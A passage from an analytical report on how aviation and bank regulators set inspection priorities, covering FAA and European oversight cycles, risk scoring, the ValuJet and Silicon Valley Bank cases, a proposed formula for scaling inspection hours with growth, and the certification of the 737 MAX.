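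The 77% figure shows how the FAA chose its inspections but not how many were wasted, because an inspection from a fixed list can still catch a serious fault. The FAA could not determine that number, since it had no process for evaluating whether the risk meetings worked. Still, the episode suggests that a new risk assessment will change little while budgets and completion targets follow the old list.

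### How the FAA plans inspections now

In July 2007 the FAA adopted an updated Air Transportation Oversight System (ATOS) to oversee all airlines under part 121, the rules for large US carriers, according to its notice *Air Transportation Oversight System Version 1.2* (2007). In 2016 it rolled out a successor, the Safety Assurance System, which now covers more than 8,800 certificates, including those of smaller operators and repair stations, according to the FAA's *Safety Assurance System (SAS)*. The FAA's *Air Carrier Oversight* divides the work into five steps.

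First, software builds a profile of the airline from its operating permissions, data on its routes and fleet, and its principal inspectors' answers to a set of questions. The profile determines which inspection questions apply. For example, an airline that flies only domestic routes doesn't get questions about international ones. According to FAA slides, the airline can see its checklists online. This helps it comply but also tells it what inspectors will ask.

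Next, a principal inspector assesses the airline's risks and draws up a two-year plan. The FAA's *SAS Acronyms and Definitions* (2022) describes risk indicators as conditions that may create hazards, and classes some as operational or organisational. Inspectors have a separate aid for airlines that are growing or shrinking fast. The principal inspector can move a planned assessment forward or back, but has to record why.

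In the third step, a manager decides how much of the plan the office can staff and assigns inspectors, starting with the risks the planner ranked highest. A shortage of inspectors should therefore affect the least urgent work.

The fourth step is the inspection itself. Inspectors use one kind of checklist to get an overview of a whole system, such as flight operations or maintenance, and more detailed ones to test whether a single process is well designed or whether staff follow it. They can also write a custom checklist for a particular concern, ride on a flight, or make a random inspection. A reviewer then checks the quality of the data before anyone draws conclusions from it.

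Finally, the principal inspector grades the findings and decides what to do. The grid below comes from the FAA's *Safety Assurance System (SAS) Phase 3 Assessment Determination Matrix* (2019), a temporary notice that introduced it. The rows show the worst outcome the inspector thinks could reasonably follow, and the columns show how often the finding would recur if the airline did nothing.

| Worst reasonable outcome | 1–3 times a year | 4–9 times a year | More than 10 times a year |
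|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries or light damage | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Moderate injuries or substantial damage | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Deaths, severe injuries or severe damage | 5 | 6 | 7 |

A grade of 0 means no findings, and any other grade requires action. From 5 upwards, the inspector does not accept that the system is performing as it should. At 7, the airline has to reconfigure the system at fault. The remedy also depends on the root cause, which the inspector must analyse first, and a manager checks the inspector's reasoning. The inspector can then add assessments to the plan.

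The FAA still uses a fixed list of inspections for other parts of American aviation, from flying instructors to crop-spraying firms, although it is moving some of these to the newer system. The FAA's *National Flight Standards Work Program Guidelines (NPG)* (2025) sets a national minimum for fiscal year 2026 and requires local offices to add inspections based on their own risk assessments. Software generates most of the list from a database of operators. If an office forgets to enter an aircraft model, the software doesn't schedule the inspections for it.

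### How European authorities set the length of a cycle

In each planning cycle, a European aviation authority must cover an airline's whole operation through audits and inspections, including unannounced ones where appropriate. The EU rule for air operations, ARO.GEN.305, requires the oversight programme to reflect the airline's nature, the complexity of its activities, the results of past oversight and an assessment of its risks, according to the copy on the legal website Lexaris.

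The cycle for an airline normally lasts no more than 24 months. An authority may extend it to 36 if the airline has met four conditions over the previous 24:

- It has identified its safety hazards and managed the risks effectively.
- It has kept full control over changes to its operation.
- Inspectors have issued no level 1 finding, the most serious kind, for a breach that seriously endangers safety.
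- It has corrected lesser faults within the time the authority allowed.

The authority may extend the cycle to 48 months if the airline also has an approved system for continuously reporting on its safety performance and compliance. It may shorten the cycle if there is evidence that safety performance has declined.

The UK inherited these rules from the EU, and the UK CAA's *CAMO.B.305 Oversight programme* sets nearly identical conditions for firms that manage aircraft airworthiness. The test is simpler for operators doing high-risk specialised work, such as carrying loads slung under helicopters. The UK CAA's *AMC1 ARO.GEN.305(d1) Oversight programme* allows them a 48-month cycle if they have managed their safety risks effectively for the past 24 months. The permitted cycle length therefore depends on the legal category as well as the danger. The rules also change often. EASA, the EU's aviation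 safety agency, published a consolidated edition of the air operations rules in March 2026, and an amending regulation followed in April.

The conditions for extending an airline's inspection cycle test how well the airline is managed, and none concerns how many people an accident could kill. A large airline and a small one can both qualify for 48 months, so the authority has to adjust the number and depth of inspections within the cycle to reflect the difference in potential harm.

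Under British guidance, the CAA should also take account of each operator's own hazard assessments when planning audits. Airlines know their operations better than a visiting inspector does, but an airline that is bad at spotting hazards will report few of them. The first condition is meant to guard against this, but it works only if inspectors check the airline's assessments against their own findings.

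### One airline under both systems

Kestrel is an invented airline that flies 30 jets on short routes and pays another firm for heavy maintenance. Last year, inspectors found the contractor's mechanics working from outdated manual pages. A full round of inspections at Kestrel takes 1,000 hours.

Under the FAA's system, Kestrel's profile leaves out questions about long flights far from any diversion airport, because Kestrel doesn't fly them. The principal maintenance inspector lists the contractor as a risk, moves the maintenance assessment from the sixth quarter of the two-year plan to the first, and records the reason. The office has only 900 hours available, so its manager staffs the maintenance assessment first and leaves 100 hours of low-priority ground-handling checks unstaffed.

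The inspectors find old manual pages again, and expect this to recur four times a year if Kestrel does nothing. They think the worst reasonable outcome is substantial damage to an aircraft, which gives a grade of 5, so they do not accept Kestrel's performance. If they had expected three recurrences a year, the grade would have been 4, and they would have accepted its performance subject to a fix. If they had thought the worst reasonable outcome was a fatal crash, four recurrences would have given a grade of 6. They trace the cause to Kestrel sending manual updates late, and schedule a detailed check that it now sends them on time.

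A European authority would probably also start with maintenance, because past results have to shape its programme. It spreads the 1,000 hours over 24 months, or 500 a year. The old manual pages are not a level 1 finding, and Kestrel corrects the problem on time. Whether the authority can then extend the cycle depends largely on whether Kestrel is managing its own risks. If Kestrel had already spotted the late updates and was dealing with them, the authority might extend the cycle to 36 months, an average of 333 hours a year. With an approved reporting system and a 48-month cycle, the average would be 250. If inspectors had to point out the problem, the authority would have good reason to stay at 24 months. If Kestrel's safety then got worse and the authority cut the cycle to 12 months, the average would rise to 1,000 hours a year.

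Both systems respond similarly to the same bad news, but they treat a well-run airline differently. The FAA's plan still covers two years, while a European authority can halve its average inspection hours by doubling the cycle to 48 months. That also doubles a new fault's average wait for the next full check, from one year to two. The authority is relying on Kestrel to report such faults sooner, which may work for faults Kestrel notices but not for those it overlooks.

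### What goes wrong with scores

Many regulators go further than the FAA's grid and combine several ratings into one risk score for each firm. A firm's rank can then depend on how the ratings are weighted. Suppose firm P scores 8 out of 10 for the danger of its work and 3 for its safety record, while firm Q scores 4 and 8, with higher scores meaning greater risk. If danger counts for 60% of the total, P ranks first, by 6.0 to 5.6. If the two ratings count equally, Q ranks first, by 6.0 to 5.5. The regulator has no evidence for choosing one set of weights over the other unless it checks past scores against later harm.

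Scores also look more precise than the judgements behind them. If two inspectors rating the same firm often differ by ten points out of 100, a firm on 71 is not meaningfully riskier than one on 68. But if the regulator audits every firm above 70, it will audit only the first. The FAA grid has thresholds too, and a finding that inspectors expect exactly ten times a year falls between its two upper bands. Inspectors can adjust the bands to the size of the operation, which helps, but two inspectors may adjust them differently.

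Grades are also hard to compare. Suppose a moderate injury is five times as bad as a minor one. A fault that causes 12 minor injuries a year then does more than twice as much harm as one that causes a single moderate injury, but the first fault gets a grade of 3 and the second gets a 4. One death and the loss of a full airliner also both count as the most severe outcome.

For rare disasters, the most important thing the grid leaves out is the chance that a finding leads to its worst outcome. Suppose two faults each recur 12 times a year and could each bring down an aircraft. The first has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing so each time and the second a 1-in-10-million chance, so the expected harm from the first is 10,000 times greater. Both get a 7 unless the inspector decides that the second outcome is too unlikely to be "reasonable".

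Bad data can distort any of these methods. Inspectors told GAO that colleagues who checked aircraft passing through, often without training on those aircraft, sometimes reported problems that did not exist. Some also wrote their findings as free text instead of using the risk codes. The database could hold thousands of entries a year for one airline, so a principal inspector could easily miss a real warning.

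Past inspections can also bias future ones. Inspectors who look harder at a firm tend to find more, which raises its risk score and brings more inspections. A firm they rarely visit has few findings and so seems safe. The European cycle carries a similar risk. An airline needs a record free of level 1 findings to earn a longer cycle, which then gives inspectors fewer chances to make such a finding.

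### Firms that score low but do much of the harm

The legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin have warned that risk-based regulators can neglect large numbers of "low-risk" firms whose combined harm is considerable. Suppose 20 high-risk firms cause five injuries each a year, and 2,000 low-risk firms cause 0.1 each. The low-risk firms then account for 200 of the 300 injuries, but a regulator that inspects the riskiest firms first may never reach them.

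Large combined harm across many low-risk firms doesn't by itself justify inspecting them. If a visit prevents 10% of a firm's injuries, it prevents 0.5 a year at a high-risk firm with five injuries and 0.01 at a low-risk firm with 0.1, so one visit to the high-risk firm prevents as many injuries as 50 visits to low-risk firms. The combined harm is a better argument for cheaper measures. A letter of advice that cut injuries by 1% at all 2,000 low-risk firms would prevent two injuries a year, as many as four visits to high-risk firms.

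That comparison assumes the low scores are right, and a regulator that never visits these firms can't know whether they are. A regulator can test the scores by visiting a random sample. If inspectors check 100 of the 2,000 firms and find no serious faults, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the group have any, assuming the inspectors would have noticed them. Almost 60 firms could still have serious faults, so the sample tests the scoring method but doesn't show that every low-scoring firm is free of them.

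A baseline inspection does reach every firm, but visiting each of the 2,000 firms once every five years takes 400 visits a year, four times as many as the sample. A baseline can also grow until it displaces inspections that respond to risk, as the FAA's fixed list did. The regulator can use the sample to adjust the baseline, adding visits where inspectors find more faults than the scores predicted and shortening visits where they repeatedly find fewer.

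Neither remedy helps if inspectors fail to recognise the faults they see. Gilbert and colleagues propose that the FAA observe inspections in the field and run table-top exercises to test how well inspectors detect lapses in safety management.

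## Raising inspection when a firm grows fast

Most regulators agree that a fast-growing firm needs more attention, but they may have any of three reasons in mind. Growth adds exposure, such as more flights or more loans. It can outpace the firm's staff and controls, which makes each flight or loan riskier than before. It also means that what inspectors knew about the firm when they drew up the inspection schedule goes out of date faster.

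Each reason calls for a different response. Extra exposure justifies more inspection hours even at a perfectly run firm, though not necessarily in proportion to its size. Strain on staff justifies closer inspection of hiring, training and supervision. Outdated information about the firm justifies an earlier visit, which can be short if little has changed except the firm's size.

Rapid growth can strain a firm quickly. If a firm doubles its workforce in a year and nobody leaves, half its staff have been there for less than twelve months. If a fifth of the original staff also leave and are replaced, newcomers make up 60% of the workforce. An inspector who last visited before the expansion has seen at most 40% of the current staff at work.

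### ValuJet's growth and the FAA's response

ValuJet, a low-fare airline based in Atlanta, began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and eight flights a day. By December 1994 it had 22 aircraft and 124 daily flights, and by May 1996 it had 52 aircraft. These figures come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997). At least 50 of the 52 aircraft had therefore joined the fleet after the FAA certified the airline.

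The company's managers could see the strain. A senior vice president who arrived in June 1994 told investigators that he found poor maintenance records and "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth". Early in 1995 he and the company's president decided to add no more than 18 to 21 aircraft a year. The fleet still grew by 26 that year, from 22 aircraft to 48.

The FAA was struggling to keep up too. From about August 1995, ValuJet put about 40 pilots a month through training. The FAA's principal operations inspector for the airline had to borrow inspectors from other units. The inspector's only assistant spent nearly all his time on flight checks. The manager of the FAA's Atlanta office asked for more staff, but his superiors refused because a staffing model indicated that the office had enough inspectors and perhaps too many in some areas. The manager said the model did not account for a rapidly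 growing airline.

The FAA inspected ValuJet often, recording 1,471 maintenance-related inspections between the airline's certification and the crash. Two larger inspections, in October 1994 and September 1995, found 35 and 58 violations, according to GAO. On 14 February 1996, staff at FAA headquarters completed a review that counted 46 violations since 1993, of which 20 were still open. They noted that inspectors had examined the airline's manuals and procedures only six times in two years and its structural inspection programme not at all. They recommended considering immediate recertification. Officials in the Atlanta office heard about the main concerns but did not see the review until after the crash.

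On 22 February the FAA began 120 days of intensive inspection at ValuJet. On 29 February the FAA's three principal inspectors for the airline wrote to its president, citing four recent mishaps and warning that ValuJet did not seem to have a structure that could handle its rapid growth. They required the airline to get FAA approval before adding any more aircraft or routes, Lopez reported in Flight International. ValuJet had planned to add 18 to 24 aircraft that year but cut the number to 14. It told the public it was slowing down to "smooth out some rough edges", and neither the airline nor the FAA disclosed the restriction.

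On 11 May, ValuJet flight 592 caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed into the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The fire started in a cargo of chemical oxygen generators. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had removed them from other ValuJet aircraft and shipped them without the required safety caps or hazard labels.

The NTSB blamed the crash on SabreTech's handling of the generators, ValuJet's poor oversight of its contractors, and the FAA's failure to require smoke detection and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. It listed the FAA's weak monitoring of ValuJet's maintenance and of SabreTech as a contributing factor. It did not name growth as a probable cause. The case is therefore poor evidence that growth alone causes crashes, or that more hours of the same inspections would have prevented this one.

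The ValuJet case is evidence that a growing firm's risks can move to places inspectors don't visit. ValuJet could not do heavy maintenance itself, so as its fleet grew it sent more aircraft to contractors. By 1 May 1996 FAA inspectors had made 306 inspections under an intensive programme, none of them at SabreTech or the other heavy maintenance contractors. The FAA's maintenance inspector for ValuJet had started to inspect SabreTech in January, but left after two or three hours to deal with a problem at another contractor. SabreTech had its own FAA inspector, who also oversaw 30 other certificate holders. After the ValuJet crash, five inspectors spent five days at SabreTech and found untagged parts, no formal training programme for mechanics, and staff signing off inspections of DC-9s without training in that aircraft's systems.

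The NTSB thought the Atlanta office was right to halt ValuJet's growth but acted too late, when the airline could no longer oversee its own maintenance. It also noted that extra inspections at ValuJet had left the office with less time for other airlines. After an earlier accident at another airline, Tower Air, the NTSB had asked the FAA to set standards for increased surveillance based on rapid growth, change, complexity and accident history, and to revise its staffing to match. The FAA replied that it was developing a new staffing model and extra surveillance requirements for new airlines.

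### How new airlines compared with established ones

Five months after the crash, GAO published a comparison of new and established airlines' scheduled services from 1990 to 1994. It counted airlines with five years' experience or less as new. An incident is an event, such as an engine malfunction, that affects or could affect safety but is less serious than an accident.

| Rate per 100,000 departures | New large airlines | Established large airlines | All new airlines | All established airlines |
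|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Incidents | 11.5 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| FAA enforcement actions | 64.3 | 7.8 | 14.9 | 7.3 |

GAO urged caution about the accident rates, partly because it used the NTSB's definition of an accident, which covers everything from a crash with no survivors to a single broken bone. The numbers were also small. New airlines had 13 accidents. At the established airlines' rate they would have had about eight, and chance alone would produce 13 or more about one time in twenty. The rate for new large airlines is more striking but comes from only four accidents.

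The incident rates are firmer evidence because new large airlines had 34 incidents, compared with about 15 if they had matched the rate of established airlines. GAO still warned against concluding that new airlines were unsafe, and about half of them had no incidents.

Enforcement actions are harder to interpret, because inspectors who visit more often have more chances to find violations. The FAA inspected new large airlines once every 20 departures and established ones once every 66. But new large airlines also had more enforcement actions per 1,000 inspections, roughly 13 compared with 5 for established ones. More frequent inspection therefore can't explain the whole difference in enforcement actions.

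GAO compared airlines by age and did not measure growth. FAA officials could only theorise that new airlines' fleets had expanded faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain aircraft. The timing of incidents gives this theory some support. If inexperience were the main problem, incident rates should have been highest in an airline's first year. At new commuter airlines, the first-year rate was about the same as at established ones, doubled by the third year, and then fell. At new large airlines, it more than tripled between the first and second years. That pattern would fit airlines that start small, expand quickly and then catch up on training and maintenance, although it could also come from too little data or from incidents that first-year airlines failed to report.

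GAO found no clear link between how often the FAA inspected an airline and how many problems it had. Up to the end of 1994, ValuJet's incident rate was 40% higher than the average for new large airlines, but it got about a third as many inspections per departure. It was inspected about once every 60 departures, close to the average for an established airline. If an office makes a steady number of inspections each month, any fast-growing airline will get fewer inspections per departure as its flights increase.

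After the ValuJet crash, the FAA's safety review recommended closer surveillance of airlines for at least their first five years. GAO recommended watching new airlines closely and adding inspections at those with high rates of problems. In response, the FAA used a national team to help local offices review new airlines through their first year. A rule based on an airline's age would have covered ValuJet, but it would not cover an airline that doubles in size in its eighth year.

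### Flights per mechanic

By 2005 the FAA had guidance for monitoring growth at airlines of any age, but its inspectors were not using it consistently, according to *Safety Oversight of an Air Carrier Industry in Transition* (2005), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. At three of the five growing low-cost airlines the auditors examined, inspectors had neither obtained growth plans nor effectively monitored the risks.

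Between 2000 and 2003, one airline's flights rose by 59% and its fleet by 56%, while its number of mechanics fell by 14%. Flights per mechanic therefore rose by about 85%. The exact figure is uncertain because the airline appears to have made the whole cut of 44 mechanics in 2003. If it had hired mechanics earlier in the period, the increase was smaller.

The FAA's guidance treated fleet growth of 10% to 15% a year as high. In 2002 this airline's fleet grew 28%, from 29 aircraft to 37, but its FAA inspectors regarded that as steady growth. They did not assess whether the airline still had enough trained mechanics. When the auditors visited its maintenance base, they found mechanics signing off tests they hadn't performed and expired supplies still available for use. The auditors saw these faults as a sign that the airline and the FAA needed to be more vigilant, though not as an immediate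 danger to flights.

Workload per qualified worker would be a better trigger for extra inspection than growth alone. Two airlines that each add 59% more flights look the same to an inspector who only counts aircraft. If one hires mechanics at the same rate, its flights per mechanic stay the same, and the main reasons to inspect it more are its extra exposure and its many new staff. If the other cuts mechanics, inspectors can ask how 86 people now do the work that used to occupy 159.

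The same ratio also shows strain at firms that are not growing. Between 2001 and 2003, five large traditional airlines cut a total of 12,873 mechanics. All five were losing money and making similar changes, but FAA inspectors increased surveillance only at the three in or near bankruptcy.

The airline may have a good answer to the inspector's question. Newer aircraft may need less maintenance, as the auditors acknowledged, or the airline may have moved the work to contractors, as many did in this period. JetBlue, for example, raised the outsourced share of its maintenance spending from 39% in 2002 to 63% in 2004. The count should therefore include contractors' labour. Including it would also have drawn the FAA's attention to SabreTech. Of the 587 people who logged hours when SabreTech worked on three ValuJet aircraft in 1996, 442 came from outside labour suppliers.

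Headcount also doesn't measure experience, so inspectors should look at the share of staff in their first year as well as the ratio. Other industries would need other ratios, such as loans per risk officer at a bank. These audits didn't test whether any of these measures predicts accidents better than growth does, but a regulator could check against its own records.

### Why the FAA's growth tools had little effect

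The FAA's 2005 guidance listed new routes as a sign of growth without specifying how many should prompt a review. Inspectors therefore concentrated on fleet size and paid too little attention to large increases in flights and destinations. At two of the low-cost airlines, inspectors were also reluctant to identify new risks late in the year because doing so would create more inspections than they could complete.

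The FAA later gave inspectors forms called decision aids, including one for rapid growth or downsizing and another for an airline's finances. In 2017 the DOT Office of Inspector General examined how these worked at regional airlines, which operated more than 40% of US commercial flights. *FAA Oversight Is Not Keeping Pace With the Changes Occurring* found the FAA's process for identifying growth ineffective in key areas and the agency's tools for assessing risk confusing and subjective. Inspectors hesitated to use the financial form because they lacked the knowledge and information to judge an airline's finances. Even when they identified a risk, the guidance was vague about how to change their inspections.

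The auditors gave the example of Republic Airways. According to CFO (2018), inspectors knew that its share price had collapsed and that a pilot shortage had forced it to cut flights, but did not think either increased the risk. They made no dramatic changes to their surveillance even after the airline filed for bankruptcy. They may have been right about the danger, since regional airlines had not had a major accident since 2009. But they relied on that judgement at an airline short of pilots, where the ratio of flights to staff would have been worth checking.

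The FAA accepted all ten of the auditors' recommendations. One was to complete the forms periodically, including in quiet times, and another was to keep the old forms. Inspectors need both to spot growth, because an inspector who first fills in a form during an expansion has nothing to compare it with. The auditors also wanted inspectors to adjust their surveillance whenever an airline's risk score was high, or record why they had not. Inspectors can still use their judgement, but a supervisor can see when they have decided not to make a change.

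The FAA planned to clarify the choices on the forms by August 2018 and to re-evaluate the form on growth and downsizing. The FAA's *Evaluation of a Certificate Holder's Management of Significant Changes* (July 2020), a notice to inspectors, updated the forms and changed when inspectors must use them.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets to $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed the next morning.

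In *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, examined his own agency's part in the failure. Supervisory hours at the bank had fallen while it was growing. If hours had followed the usual 0.7 elasticity, they would have grown by a factor of (211/71)^0.7, or about 2.1. Even then, supervisors would have spent 28% less time per dollar of assets than before. The 0.7 figure comes from comparing large and small banks, so it is a rough guide to how hours should change as a single bank grows, but it is hard to see why they should fall.

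Part of the problem was that the Federal Reserve supervised banks with less than $100 billion in assets under a programme for regional banks, and larger ones under a programme with bigger teams and stricter standards. It used average assets over four quarters to decide when a bank had passed $100 billion, which delayed the change for fast-growing banks. Silicon Valley Bank moved to the large-bank programme in 2021. Barr described a "cliff effect", in which the bank suddenly faced much heavier requirements that it had not prepared for. Its new supervisors also had to get to know the bank while it was still growing.

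Supervisors were also reluctant to overturn a recent good rating, and some told Barr's reviewers that they felt pressure to gather more evidence before reaching a critical conclusion. But a rating from 2019 was based on a bank with a third of the assets it held at the end of 2021.

When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had been slow to make it fix these problems, so more inspection hours might not have saved it. Earlier inspection would have helped mainly by letting supervisors start pressing for fixes when the bank was smaller and had more time to make them.

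### Whether fast growth predicts trouble

Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2018), in *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, studied American banks from 1973 to 2014. They compared the 25% of banks whose lending had grown fastest over three years with the 25% whose lending had grown slowest. Over the next three years, the fast growers' shares did significantly worse, and the banks became less profitable and set aside more money for bad loans. Mergers did not explain the difference. The researchers concluded that bankers, analysts and investors had probably all been too optimistic about loans made during the rapid growth.

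Foos, Norden and Weber (2010) studied more than 16,000 banks in 16 countries in *Loan Growth and Riskiness of Banks*. They found that unusually fast loan growth led to higher provisions for losses over the next three years and to lower capital ratios.

A new loan rarely goes bad in its first few months, so fast growth can make a bank look safer for a while. Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans, of which $3 million are bad. If it doubles its loans to $200 million, the share of bad loans drops from 3% to 1.5% before the new borrowers have had time to default. A regulator that waits for that share to rise will start extra inspections after the bank has made the risky loans.

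These results may not apply to other industries, because a bank can grow quickly by lending to people other banks have turned down, while airlines don't usually grow by taking on riskier customers. The research also doesn't fully explain Silicon Valley Bank's failure, since its losses came from bonds rather than bad loans. The evidence that growth itself raises risk for airlines is mainly GAO's figures on new carriers and the experience of investigators and auditors.

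### Growth as a sign of good management

Firms often grow because they are good at what they do. Customers may prefer a reliable airline, and an expanding airline may be buying newer aircraft. The auditors wrote in 2005 that growth is not inherently unsafe if an airline manages it carefully. If inspectors treat every growing firm as suspect, they will spend many hours checking firms that are well run.

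A short check before any full inspection would reduce that waste. Suppose ten airlines are growing quickly and two of them are under strain. Giving all ten a full extra inspection of 400 hours each would take 4,000 hours. Spending 40 hours reviewing hiring, training and contractors at each airline, then fully inspecting the two under strain, would take 1,200. The saving depends on the short review finding the right two. If it also flagged two healthy airlines by mistake, the total would still be only 2,000 hours, but missing a strained airline could have serious consequences.

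Extra scrutiny may also protect established firms from competition, because it takes up managers' time and a small newcomer has fewer managers to spare. If it slows a safer airline's growth, passengers stay on more dangerous airlines for longer. Established firms have an interest in rules that single out newcomers, such as a five-year period of heavier inspection. A workload ratio is fairer because it applies equally to an old airline that is cutting staff.

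When firms pay for inspection by the hour, as American nuclear plants do, adding hours because a firm is growing acts as a tax on growth. A regulator can avoid this by funding the extra hours from a levy on the whole industry.

Inspecting a growing firm more is also a much milder step than stopping its growth. ValuJet's principal operations inspector believed he had no right to ask the airline to slow down while it was meeting its requirements, but he would not have needed that right to ask for more inspectors. A cap on growth makes more sense when a regulator has found serious faults or can't supply the inspectors the growth requires.

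### A rule that rises smoothly

A regulator could combine size and strain in a simple formula:

hours = H × S^0.7 × √W

H is the hours spent on the last full round of inspection. S is the firm's expected size over the coming period divided by its size at that last round. W is the change in workload per qualified worker, counting contractors' staff, over the same time, and is never less than 1. The table applies the formula to four airlines that each got 1,000 hours in the last round.

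| What has changed since the last round | S | W | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 59% more flights, 59% more mechanics | 1.59 | 1.00 | 1,380 |
| 59% more flights, 14% fewer mechanics | 1.59 | 1.85 | 1,880 |
| Same flights, 30% fewer mechanics | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1,200 |

The power of 0.7 is based on how bank supervisors behave, and the square root is a guess, used to limit the effect of an unproven ratio on the schedule. A regulator with better evidence should change both. The regulator does the short check before assigning the hours for strain. If the check shows that the firm has coped, for instance because its new aircraft need less maintenance, the regulator can set W back to 1.

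Inspection hours change gradually under this formula. A bank with $101 billion in assets gets about 1.4% more hours than one with $99 billion, so neither the bank nor its supervisors face a sudden jump in hours. The formula also keeps increases small for very small firms. An airline that goes from two aircraft to four has doubled in size, but its inspection hours rise only a little because they start from a low base.

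The timing of visits should depend on growth too. One option is to inspect a firm before it has grown by more than half since its last full inspection, and to treat its old rating as expired once it passes that point. For a firm growing at a rate of g a year, the longest interval between full inspections is ln 1.5 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 22 months at 25% growth and seven months if the firm doubles every year. At 10% growth it would be more than four years, so the regulator's ordinary schedule would apply.

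Some thresholds will remain, because laws often attach stricter requirements to firms above a certain size. The regulator can start moving a firm to stricter supervision early, for example when it expects the firm to cross the threshold within two years. A bank with $71 billion in assets that is growing at 25% a year will reach $100 billion in about 18 months. At the 72% a year that Silicon Valley Bank averaged from 2019 to 2021, it would take less than eight months. In either case, supervisors from the large-bank programme would start work when the bank had $71 billion, and the bank would know that stricter requirements were coming.

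The formula sets only the number of hours, and ValuJet's case shows that extra hours can be spent in the wrong place. They should go first to what the firm has added since the last full round of inspections, such as new bases, new contractors and recently hired staff. The regulator's staffing model also has to use forecasts of growth. Otherwise the regulator will budget for fewer inspectors than the formula requires, as happened in Atlanta.

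## Inspecting complex firms and new technology

A fast-growing airline mostly needs more of the inspections its regulator already knows how to do, but a firm with complex or unfamiliar technology may need different kinds. Boeing's chief engineer for the 787 Dreamliner said the FAA's certification of the aircraft took 200,000 hours. Existing rules did not cover the 787's lithium batteries, so the FAA wrote nine special conditions for them. In January 2013 the batteries on two aircraft caught fire or gave off smoke, and the FAA grounded the fleet. A former FAA engineer testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the batteries in steel, but managers had left the decision to Boeing staff who acted for the FAA. After the fires, the FAA required a steel container. This account comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of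 the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff.

Hazards can arise from interactions between parts that each work properly. An inspector who checks 20 components separately makes 20 checks, but there are 190 pairs of components that might affect each other. Doubling the components to 40 roughly quadruples the pairs, to 780. Nobody can test them all, and choosing the ones that matter takes knowledge of that particular system.

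Checklists are less useful for inspecting new technology because regulators write them from experience with older technology. A checklist based on how older batteries fail may have no question about how a lithium battery catches fire.

Past safety records are also much less useful for judging new technology. Under US rules, a failure that could destroy an airliner must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, according to the FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024). If a new system flies a million hours without such a failure, the regulator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below three per million hours, which is 3,000 times the limit. An older system's record helps only if the new system behaves like it. The regulator therefore has to rely on the firm's analysis, and inspectors should spend much of their effort testing the assumptions behind it.

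### Perrow and the high-reliability researchers

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled one, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to stop or improvise. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, because problems in one department spread slowly to others. A dam is tightly coupled, but its operators can usually understand what is going wrong. Perrow rated nuclear plants high on both complexity and coupling.

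Perrow thought systems that are both complex and tightly coupled were impossible to manage well. Tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses because there is no time to debate, but complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement because nobody has planned for the failure they face. Extra safety devices may not help either, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. If Perrow is right, a plant whose parts all pass inspection can still have an accident.

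A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that ran hazardous operations with few serious accidents. On aircraft carriers, they found that officers normally rely on rank, but even a junior sailor can stop a landing during flight operations. Crews train constantly, several people check the same thing, and commanders reward sailors who report their own mistakes. These crews switch between central and local control, which Perrow had thought impossible.

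Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near misses with American nuclear weapons. He found that there had been more dangerous incidents than the good official record suggested, and that the organisations involved often explained them away instead of learning from them. He concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better.

The dispute remains unsettled. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so its work cannot show that the same habits would prevent accidents elsewhere. Perrow's theory is hard to test because almost any system looks complex after an accident, and a long period without accidents may be luck. The Berkeley findings are also less reassuring about new technology, since an aircraft carrier crew learns by repeating nearly the same operation thousands of times.

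Inspectors can act on both theories. They can trace one plausible fault, such as a false sensor reading, through every system and department it would reach. They can also work out how much time staff would have to respond, and watch a drill to see whether a junior worker can stop the operation.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX changed during certification

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit larger engines to the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The new engines sat higher and further forward, which made the nose tend to pitch up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

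As first designed, MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The system could activate repeatedly, and it relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, although every aircraft had two.

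Boeing had used software with the same name as the 737 MAX's on a military tanker, but the tanker's version took data from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. Experience with the tanker would therefore have revealed little about the 737 MAX.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157.

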